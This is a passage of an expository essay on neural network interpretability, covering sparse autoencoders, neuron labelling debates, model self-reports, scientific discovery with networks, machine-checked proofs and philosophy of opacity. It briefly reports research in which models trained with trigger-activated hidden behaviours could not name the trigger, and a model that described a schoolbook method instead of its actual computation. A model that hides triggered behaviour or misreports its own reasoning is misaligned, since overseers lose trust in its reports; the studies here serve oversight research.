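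The penalty also guarantees some error. If λ is 0.1 and only one feature is present, the total is smallest when the autoencoder sets that feature's strength 0.05 too low. A feature with a strength of 2 becomes 1.95, and one with a strength of 0.04 disappears. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. This avoids lowering the strengths of the features that are kept, but it still discards the weak ones.

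### How features get their labels

The autoencoder's features are identified only by number. To name one, researchers collect the passages or pictures that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. When there are millions of features, they usually have a language model do this.

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard way of scoring such labels in "Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models" (2023). In the paper, one model writes a label for a neuron. Another model sees only the label and some new text, and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each word. The score depends on how well the predictions match the real activations. If the real activations for five words are 0, 0, 9, 0 and 1, and the predictions are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.99.

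A label can score well on this sort of test and still be wrong. For example, a feature might respond only to French rivers but be labeled "rivers". Suppose the test uses ten passages that activate the feature, all about the Seine or the Loire, and ten random passages that mention no river. A model that relies on the label will sort all 20 correctly. The test would need a passage about a river outside France, such as the Danube, to expose the mistake.

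Researchers can also test a feature by changing its strength and observing the model's output. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic reported millions of features in one layer of its language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge even in answers to unrelated questions. This showed that the feature influences what the model writes, which its label alone could not have shown.

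### What the autoencoders leave out

Researchers can measure the unexplained part by replacing the network's activations with the autoencoder's copy of them. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in "Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" (2024), using an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The copy may look accurate on average, but the part it missed evidently mattered a good deal to the model's predictions.

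Chris Olah of Anthropic has suggested that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay about interpretability. Joshua Engels and colleagues borrowed the term for "Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" (2024). They found that a linear formula applied to the original activations could predict about half of an autoencoder's error and more than 90% of the variation in the error's size. Bigger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. The half of the error that the formula could not predict also seemed to contain fewer features that a bigger autoencoder might still learn, so adding features alone may not eliminate that half.

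Some of the remainder may come from the assumption that every feature is a single direction. "Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" (Engels et al., 2024) showed that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. Moving an activation around the circle changed the model's answer to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. "When Models Manipulate Manifolds" (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, 2025) describes a more elaborate case. Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line to determine when to start a new one, and it represents that number as a position on a curve. A sparse autoencoder divides this curve into separate features, each covering a range of lengths. A researcher who saw only the list of features could label all of them correctly and overlook the curve.

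The list of features also depends on chance. In "Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared between runs. The size of the list matters as well. In "Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues broke features down further, splitting one for Einstein into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". It is hard to say which of these the network actually uses. According to *The Story So Far*, a history of the field, different teams who mapped the same model reported different results.

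A good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features exist. *stefanhex's shortform* describes an informal experiment with k-means, a method that sorts activations into groups and replaces each activation with its group's average. K-means accounted for 72–87% of the variance in the activations, about as much as basic sparse autoencoders but less than better ones, even though it does not assume that activations are sums of features. Autoencoders can also find features in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Some features of trained networks clearly come from learning, but the usual overall scores are often similar for trained and random networks.

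Practical results have been mixed. Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and said they would give such research a lower priority. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary from Stanford University, notes that sparse autoencoders also did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a test of methods for detecting concepts in language models and steering the models' behavior. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used related methods to diagram how Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches its answers, and got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried ("On the Biology of a Large Language Model", 2025).

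The missing part may still be possible to describe in words. It may consist of ordinary features too weak for the autoencoder to record, or of curves that it splits into pieces. Researchers could describe circles easily once they knew to look for them.

### The selection problem

Researchers' methods favour structure that people can name. Researchers train autoencoders to split a network's activity into parts that are rarely active, because those are easier to label. A person or language model can then label a part only if they find something familiar in the examples that activate it. When researchers write up their results, they show the clearest features. This process is almost certain to produce a list of readable features, whatever else the network contains.

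The parts of a network that people can interpret may not be the most important ones. DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from image classifiers and measured how much performance fell. Neurons that responded to one recognisable thing, such as cats, mattered no more to performance than neurons with confusing responses. Facebook AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* reports an experiment that changed how selective neurons were during training. Discouraging neurons from specialising in one class raised accuracy on new pictures by more than two percentage points, while encouraging them to specialise quickly made the network worse.

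These experiments on single neurons in image classifiers show that a researcher who studied only the cat neurons would have missed much of what the networks relied on. They do not show that the confusing neurons held anything that humans could not articulate, because a neuron may be confusing simply because it contributes to many simple patterns.

A part of a network can also look like a jumble because the researcher lacks the relevant concept. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical person who knows little thermodynamics examining a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. The examples that activate it would seem to this person to have nothing in common, although a physicist could name it at once. This possibility counts against treating unlabelled features as alien concepts, but it also means that nobody can tell by inspection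 how many of them a better-informed person could name.

The number of readable parts in a network is a poor measure of how well people understand it, because the network may depend heavily on the parts they cannot read. A better test would keep the parts that people can describe, remove the others, and measure how much of the network's ability remains. Measuring GPT-4's loss when it ran on the autoencoder's copy of its activations is a more lenient test, because the copy included every feature, whether or not anyone could name it.

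### Cammarata's essay

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the people who first described the cat-and-car neuron, withdrew the usual explanation of it. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have one central meaning and that researchers were wrong to treat networks as tangled. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis, but he concludes, as quoted in Exame, that almost the whole network is interpretable if people look closely enough.

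He returned to the pictures that activated the neuron in InceptionV1, looked for a single thing they might show, and settled on a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. He saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the network. In a revision on 30 October, he clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape.

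Cammarata uses the term "recursive generalisation" for the way a neuron branches out during training from one pattern to related ones. One neuron in a language model responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think that it mixed unrelated things. Another neuron responded to "pr", but also to long strings of apparently random characters in web addresses and to some Bengali. Cammarata thought this one really did mix unrelated things until he decoded the strings and found words with "pr" in them. The Bengali, once translated, fitted the pattern too.

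The essay also attributes unreadable neurons to older network designs. When Cammarata first studied InceptionV1, he found almost no readable neurons in its last layer. Engineers have since changed the design of such networks to help deep layers learn. With those changes, but the same network size and amount of training data, nearly every neuron in the last layer became easy to interpret.

| Network | What Cammarata examined | Result |
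|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 with newer design features | last layer | 99–100% of neurons easy to interpret |
| GPT-2 XL | random sample of 500 neurons | about 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B | preliminary audit of neuron poles | about 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Neurons in newer language models can have either sign, and the two may have different functions, so Cammarata counts them separately.

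The figure for GPT-2 XL is the most striking because, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. With a random sample of 500, the sampling error on a figure of 70% is only about four points either way, but a different standard for what counts as one meaning could change the figure much more. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against comparing the old 1.7% with the new 90%, because they measure different things.

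One of the neurons Cammarata describes is for feeling vindicated when a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one. English has no word for that feeling, and nobody would have put it on a list of concepts to probe for. Yet one sentence conveys it, and most people have probably felt it. If most of a network's unfamiliar concepts are like this one, people had not put them into words because they had no reason to.

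### Replies and further tests

Landymore (2026) reports in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, praised the essay and that one of his employees called it "a major moment in scientific history". The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, so OpenAI's staff were not entirely neutral judges.

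According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought its definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose, and some of its examples still looked polysemantic to him.

His objection matters because people are good at finding something in common between any set of things. *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, among other things, and explains that Italy makes or grows all of them. That label may capture what the neuron responds to, or it may only show the ingenuity of the person who thought of it. Researchers can test it by using it to predict what else will activate the neuron, such as Italian shoes, and what will not, such as a red sports car from Japan. They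 should also try to label random directions with the same method and effort. If those labels predict activations nearly as well, the labels for neurons mean little.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. They test whether someone can use a description of a neuron to predict how it will fire or to write new text that activates it, with random directions for comparison. They conclude that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. One of their neurons responds to "Colorado" and, rarely, to "tornado". The words end in the same letters, and Colorado has tornadoes, so this could count as one meaning with an offshoot or, more strictly, as two meanings.

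Another way to judge a neuron is by its effect rather than by what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) worked out which words each neuron's output makes more likely. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Gospels. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its effect is the same even though the two topics seem unrelated. An automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention John.

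Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. This does not show that each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron could contribute unrelated concepts in different cases. They also switched neurons off, and usually had to switch off many before the model got a fact wrong. The model's knowledge of a fact was therefore spread across many neurons, but most of them represented something a person could recognise as related to the fact.

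The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used readable neurons to detect harmful text, choosing them by reading what activates them and what they contribute. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A few well-chosen neurons thus capture much, but not all, of the relevant information. The rest may be spread thinly over other neurons that are just as readable.

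Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters* says that neurons do not always correspond to individual, interpretable computations, and looks for a better way to divide a network into parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise expect the units of explanation to be hidden variables that researchers have to infer, as physicists inferred subatomic particles.

A network might remain hard to understand even if every neuron had a clear label. Nanda's other worry, as Hindustan Times reports it, is that a neuron with an innocent label may do something quite different in combination with others. The number of neurons adds to the difficulty. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons each, or about 3.3 million poles at two per neuron. If 2–4% of these are not yet understood, that leaves between 66,000 and 131,000. Describing the rest at ten words each would take about 30 million words, and the reader would still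 have to work out how they combine.

Such a list would be as hard to use as a dictionary of German noun genders. Cammarata's evidence counts against the idea that networks consist largely of parts no human could grasp, but it is compatible with the claim that some of what they do cannot be stated briefly enough for a person to use. He argues that networks get easier to understand as more of their parts are explained, because each explanation limits what the neighbouring parts can mean, as in a crossword. That would help people work out the full explanation, though perhaps not hold it in their heads. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2024 that he did not expect people ever to be able to interpret what goes on inside them, for fundamental reasons. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* presents his remark alongside Cammarata's essay, which contains evidence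 that Bengio's view would have to explain.

### Whether a model can say what it has learned

Researchers can also ask a language model how it does a task. But the model has been trained on a great deal of text in which people explain how they do things, so it may repeat their explanations instead of describing its own processing.

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features estimate the rough size of the total, while others compute its last digit, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these lead to 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. That method gives the right answer for any sum, but it doesn't match the steps they had traced, so the explanation is at best what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behaviourally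 faithful.

Models are better at reporting what they have learned than how they work. In "Connecting the Dots" (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained language models on the distances between known cities and one labelled only "City 50337". The training data did not include the city's name or country. Afterwards the model could identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it. In a similar experiment, models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write out its definition. The models were unreliable, however, especially when they were small or the structure was complex.

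The statement "City 50337 is Paris" is articulation in the full sense, because it lets another person work out new distances without the model. But Paris already had a name, and anyone with a map and a pair of compasses could have identified it from a few of the distances.

In "Tell Me About Yourself" (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues asked models about their own behaviour. They trained GPT-4o to prefer risky options in multiple-choice questions, without using words such as "risk" in the examples. The model then described itself as bold and inclined to take risks. They also trained other models to show a behaviour only in response to a particular trigger. Those models could sometimes report that they had a hidden behaviour, but when asked, they normally could not state the trigger they were responding to, although the researchers could have described it in a sentence.

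Lindsey tested self-report in "Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models" (2025). He found the direction for a concept by comparing activations, added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Because he knew which concept he had added, he could check the answer. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. Success depended on the layer and on how strongly he added the direction. When the model failed, the concept was still in its activations, because Lindsey had put it there.

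In all these experiments, the researchers knew the answer and could say it in ordinary words. For a harder test, they could train a model on measurements that follow a regularity nobody has described, have it output a rule, and give the rule to people who must predict new measurements without the model.

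## Scientific models and the laws drawn from them

Scientists already train networks on measurements whose regularities nobody has fully described. One such network picked out halicin, a molecule that kills bacteria. In *The Age of AI* (2021), the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher claimed that this network had detected aspects of reality that people had missed and perhaps could not detect at all.

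### How a network found an antibiotic

Jonathan Stokes and colleagues at MIT described the discovery in "A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery" (2020). They tested 2,335 molecules, many of them approved drugs, on the bacterium *E. coli* and found that 120 stopped it from growing. They then trained a network to predict these results from the molecules' structures.

The network starts with a few numbers for each atom and bond, such as the atom's element and whether the bond is single or double. It repeatedly combines each bond's numbers with those of neighbouring bonds, so that they reflect a larger part of the molecule. It then adds the numbers into one list for the whole molecule and calculates the probability that the molecule stops *E. coli* from growing.

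Stokes and colleagues used the network to score about 6,000 molecules that companies had developed as drugs. In the laboratory, 51 of the 99 with the highest scores stopped *E. coli* from growing, compared with 2 of the 63 with the lowest. The researchers chose halicin, once a candidate for treating diabetes, because it looked unlike existing antibiotics and seemed unlikely to be toxic. It killed several kinds of drug-resistant bacteria and worked against infections in mice.

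These tests are good evidence that the network had found a real pattern. Kissinger and his co-authors drew a stronger conclusion, partly because people could not say precisely why halicin worked. But how halicin kills bacteria is a question about the drug, and Stokes and colleagues had a partial answer. Halicin seems to disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterium's membrane, which the cell needs to produce energy. They did not find out what led the network to select halicin. It may have been something familiar, since they note that halicin resembles a family of antiparasitic drugs that contain a nitro group (a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms).

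In "Discovery of a Structural Class of Antibiotics with Explainable Deep Learning" (2023), Felix Wong and colleagues looked for parts of molecules that predict antibiotic activity. They tested 39,312 compounds on *Staphylococcus aureus*, trained new neural networks on the results and used them to score more than 12 million other compounds. For the most promising ones, a program trimmed atoms and bonds from the edges of each molecule to find a smaller piece that would still score highly by itself. It used the same kind of tree search as AlphaGo to decide which cuts to try. When several molecules shared a piece, the researchers treated them as a possible new class of antibiotics. They tested 283 compounds, and one of the classes worked in mice against MRSA, a form of *S. aureus* that resists many antibiotics.

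A chemist with a drawing of the shared piece can check whether another molecule contains it without using the network. The drawing is an incomplete statement, because the rest of a molecule can prevent the piece from working, and it does not explain why the piece harms bacteria. Still, it shows how weak the inference from halicin was. Nobody had stated what the first network responded to, but they had not searched its predictions this way either.

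### Newton's law from recorded orbits

A drawing of a molecule is a fairly imprecise statement, and physicists want an equation. They already know the correct equation for planetary motion, so they can check whether a network has found it.

Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on 30 years of positions of the Sun, the planets and their large moons ("Rediscovering Orbital Mechanics with Machine Learning", 2023). One part of the network calculates the force between each pair of bodies from their separation and an adjustable number for each body. The program then applies Newton's second law, dividing the total force on a body by its number to get its acceleration, so the number acts as the body's mass. The researchers also built in Newton's third law, that two bodies pull on each other equally, but not how the force depends on mass or distance.

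They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a table of numbers. A program starts with simple formulas, alters and combines those that fit best, and penalises long ones. If the force is 36 at a distance of 1, 9 at a distance of 2 and 4 at a distance of 3, the search should arrive at 36/r². From the forces inside the trained network, Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation:

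F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Training had also produced good estimates of the masses. The network clearly represents the force, because the force carries information about the bodies and the program uses it in every prediction. But the researchers had decided in advance that there would be a force between each pair of bodies, so they knew which numbers to give the symbolic regression.

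In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their past ones. On new solar systems, its predictions had an r² above 0.9999. Johannes Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses also predicted positions very well, decades before Newton explained why planets follow them. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer had learned Newton's explanation as well as how to predict positions.

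They used a test they call an inductive bias probe. They gave the network a few examples of a new task and observed how it filled in the rest, since a learner's guesses show which cases it treats as alike. Unlike an ordinary probe, this test does not read the network's activations.

The simplest version involves a counter that moves along a row of squares. The network sees only the moves. Starting from square 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on square 2. The researchers invent a task by giving each square a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network on a few sequences with their labels. If the network has learned to keep track of the square, it should give both of these sequences the same label, even if it has seen only one of them. The researchers repeat this with many random tasks and calculate two scores:

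R = P( m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

Here x and x′ are sequences of moves, φ(x) is the square where x ends, m(x) is the label the network gives x, and P is a probability. R is high if the network gives the same label to sequences that end on the same square, and D is high if it gives different labels to sequences that end on different squares. Both are necessary, because a network that labelled every sequence 0 would have a perfect R and a D of zero.

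With five squares, a transformer always predicted a legal next move, but it scored only 0.48 for R and 0.68 for D, on a scale adjusted so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. Networks trained on the board game Othello tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. They had apparently learned enough about the board to perform the task they were trained on.

For the planets, the equivalent of the square is the list of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determines what happens next under Newton's laws. Vafa and colleagues adapted the transformer to 100 small tasks based on these quantities. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones. They also trained it to output the force on each planet and applied symbolic regression to its outputs, which produced a different law for each of five samples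 of solar systems. One law made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. Applying the same method to a model given the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law in every sample.

The nonsensical formulas are a reason to be cautious about symbolic regression, because it returns the best formula it can find whether or not the network has learned a law. The test also shows only how a network adapts to new tasks, and the network may contain information that a little retraining does not reveal.

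In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined how the transformer represented position. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The network began training with no information about which bins were close together, and it never fully learned this. An ordinary probe recovered the true coordinates from the network's internal representations with an r² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly cannot accurately calculate the distances on which gravity depends.

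Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on a simpler problem, a single planet orbiting a fixed sun. They entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make the networks less sensitive to small errors. The probe results depended on how many past positions the network could use.

| Past positions available | r² for the shape of the ellipse | r² for the force |
|---|---|---|
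| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The network seemed to fit an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did, when it had a long history of positions, and to calculate a force, as Newton did, when it had only two. The Keplerian version predicted far ahead more accurately because noise affected it less.

The second result is less surprising than it looks. Over a short time step, acceleration is roughly proportional to the next position minus twice the current one plus the previous one. If a planet moves from 0 to 1 and then to 1.9, this gives 1.9 − 2 + 0 = −0.1, so a force is pulling it back. A network that predicts the next position from the last two therefore almost inevitably contains information about the force. The researchers also did not intervene on the activations to check that the networks used the information the probes found.

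Even so, the experiment makes the earlier failure easier to interpret. A network that has not learned Newton's law may have learned Kepler's ellipses, which are just as real and easy to state. Liu and colleagues point out that using their probes requires knowing what to look for. An astronomer before Kepler would not have known to look for ellipses or forces, and might have found the same network incomprehensible.

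### What protein and genome models contain

Biologists often have no equation to check a network against. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the small molecules that link into a chain to form the protein. In a cell, the chain usually folds into a stable, low-energy shape. AlphaFold normally also receives the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so these sequences give clues about which parts touch. AlphaFold could be relying on those clues without representing what makes a shape stable.

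In "State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold" (2022), James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov withheld the sequences of related proteins that AlphaFold normally uses and gave it candidate shapes for each protein, some nearly right and others badly wrong. AlphaFold's confidence ranked the candidates by accuracy better than earlier methods did. They concluded that AlphaFold had learned something like an energy function, a score for how well a shape suits a sequence, and that it uses the related sequences to find the right region of possible shapes to search.

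A score can rank shapes correctly without being based on physics, since it may only reflect what known proteins tend to look like. In 2025, Matthew Masters and colleagues reported a related weakness in programs that predict how proteins bind other molecules, including AlphaFold 3. They replaced the amino acids in a protein's binding pocket so that the other molecule should no longer fit or should have little to bind to. The programs often placed the molecule in the pocket anyway. This shows that accurate predictions for natural proteins can come from something cruder than an energy function, though it does not refute the earlier finding, which concerned a different program and task.

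Protein language models learn by predicting hidden amino acids in millions of sequences. They are not given protein shapes, yet they contain information about which amino acids touch. In "Protein Language Models Learn Evolutionary Statistics of Interacting Sequence Motifs" (2024), Zhidian Zhang and colleagues investigated how one of these models, ESM-2, does this. They changed each amino acid in turn and recorded how the model's predictions changed elsewhere in the sequence, which revealed the pairs it linked. They then hid most of the sequence and restored short stretches. ESM-2 recovered the links best when the stretches around both amino acids were restored. It therefore seems to have memorized pairs of short patterns that often occur together, rather than computing how the whole chain folds. People could write down any of these pairs, though there may be far too many to remember.

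Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. Elana Simon and James Zou compared the features they found in ESM-2 with a database of protein annotations ("InterPLM", 2025). In one layer, up to 2,548 features matched known concepts, such as the places where a protein binds a metal, while no layer had more than 46 neurons that matched. Some features were active on proteins for which the database had no matching annotation. In one case, a second database confirmed that the protein contained the pattern, so the feature had detected a known pattern that was missing from the protein's entry in the first database.

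Garyk Brixi and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results from Evo 2, a model trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all forms of life. Some of its features corresponded to the boundaries between the protein-coding and non-coding parts of a gene, and to stretches of DNA that viruses had inserted into bacteria. The virus feature was also active on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store to recognise the same virus later. Nobody had labelled these for the model, but biologists already knew where they came from.

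These studies identified features by comparing them with a database, so they could not have recognised an entirely new biological concept. Research that Goodfire and the company Prima Mente reported in January 2026 came closer to finding new biology. Prima Mente had a model that detected Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. The researchers found that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, a pattern that takes only a sentence to describe. A simpler classifier that they built on fragment length did better on a separate group of patients than classifiers based on previously reported signs. Fragment length may also depend on how a clinic handles blood samples, so the result needs testing at more clinics.

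### Murmurations of elliptic curves

Mathematicians can go one step further and prove that a pattern is real. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + x + 1. Number theorists also count solutions in clock arithmetic, using clocks with a prime number p of hours. On a clock with five hours, eight pairs (x, y) solve this equation. They then record the difference between p and the number of solutions:

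a₅ = 5 − 8 = −3

Each curve has one such number for every prime. It also has a rank, which measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. A curve has finitely many of these solutions if its rank is 0 and infinitely many if its rank is higher.

Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver found that simple machine learning programs could predict a curve's rank from its list of numbers. In 2022, with Alexey Pozdnyakov, they took thousands of curves of similar complexity and averaged the numbers separately for each rank. When they plotted the averages against p, the points rose and fell in waves, and the waves for rank 0 and rank 1 were nearly mirror images. They called the waves murmurations, after the flocks that starlings form.

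The following year, Nina Zubrilina proved an exact formula for the waves in modular forms, a larger family of mathematical objects, a small part of which corresponds to elliptic curves. Will Sawin and Andrew Sutherland later proposed a formula for elliptic curves themselves. The data had been available for years, but nobody noticed the waves until the programs' success gave people a reason to look. People, rather than the programs, identified the pattern by looking at a graph, and the first proof came about a year later.

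### Proofs that machines can check and people cannot follow

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in which an unreleased model had written out its results in full. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results.

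Many of the manuscripts came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The author has to write out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the basic rules of logic. By 8 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts over a sign error. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) reports that 300 of the remaining 719 had Lean versions of their main results.

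Lean cannot check whether the formal statement expresses what people meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally defines "prime" to include every odd number. The proof would be easy and Lean would accept it. Two days after the withdrawals, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

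One of the unformalised results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that certain zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all have a real part of 1/2. OpenAI claimed to have proved that the function has no zeros with a real part greater than 7/8, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that this would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics (Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*).

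On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the full Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and the proof in Lean, but no ordinary paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). The next day, the organisation that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). Independent programs confirmed the steps, and reviewers found that the formal statement matched the original hypothesis.

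The proof has about 17 million lines. Reading one line per second for eight hours a day, without pausing to think, would take about 590 days. Alpöge himself does not yet understand all of its arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

Each line of the proof is in symbols that a trained person can read and check, so nothing in it is impossible to put into words, as a network's weights might be. The proof is too long for anyone to use, but a shorter one may exist. Alpöge first put the length at over 250,000 pages, then said that this was a joke and that the figure was 60,000. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he expects most of the material to be unnecessary. In principle, a computer could find the shortest proof by checking every shorter text in turn, but there are far too many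 to check. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says that mathematicians are also checking a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, it will show that a much shorter proof exists.

Mathematicians disagree about what such results are worth. Before OpenAI's October release, more than two dozen Fields medallists warned in an open letter that the industry's rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics. Terence Tao said in March that people value problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge's proof may contain such a connection, but somebody must find it among the 17 million lines before readers can use it elsewhere.

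De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that this matters to what a proof is. A mathematician who follows a proof does not have to take anyone's word for the result, because she can see why it is true. For most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas behind it. Mathematicians came to regard formal proofs as the ideal because they leave nothing out, while ordinary proofs have gaps and often small mistakes. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that mathematicians may have to decide whether certainty was really what they wanted, now that machines produce formal proofs in bulk.

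The title of their essay is too harsh. A proof that nobody follows still settles whether the statement is true, and mathematicians can safely build on it. But the objection is right that Lean cannot supply understanding. A person can verify any line of Alpöge's proof and still have no idea why the zeros lie on the line.

### Philosophers on opacity and understanding

Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of opacity in "The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods" (2009). A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know everything about it that bears on whether to trust or accept its result. It is essentially opaque if her nature makes it impossible for her ever to know this. Humphreys was writing about simulations, in which a computer performs far more steps than anyone could follow. He thought this was new in science, because philosophers had always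 assumed that a human mind could survey the reasoning. Lemos and colleagues' network also performs too many multiplications for anyone to follow, but the law they drew from it can be written on one line.

Emily Sullivan argued in "Understanding from Machine Learning Models" (2022) that link uncertainty, rather than opacity, is usually what prevents scientists from learning from a network. Link uncertainty is her term for a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to represent. Opacity need not prevent understanding, since someone can use a program to multiply the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and understand what the answer means without knowing the order in which the program multiplies them.

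She compared two image classifiers. One recognises skin cancer, and doctors have plenty of independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to disease. The other guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site, and the researchers who built it suggested that hormones before birth affect the shape of the face. But the network could have been responding to glasses, make-up or the angle of the camera. The networks are equally opaque, but only the first adds much to what scientists understand, because there is good evidence for the link it relies on.

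Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in "The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning" (2022) that explaining a phenomenon with a network does require some understanding of the network. Sullivan's example partly supports them, because researchers have to learn something about what the second classifier responds to in order to find out whether it uses the shape of the face or the make-up. They can often learn enough by changing the photographs, without following all the classifier's arithmetic.

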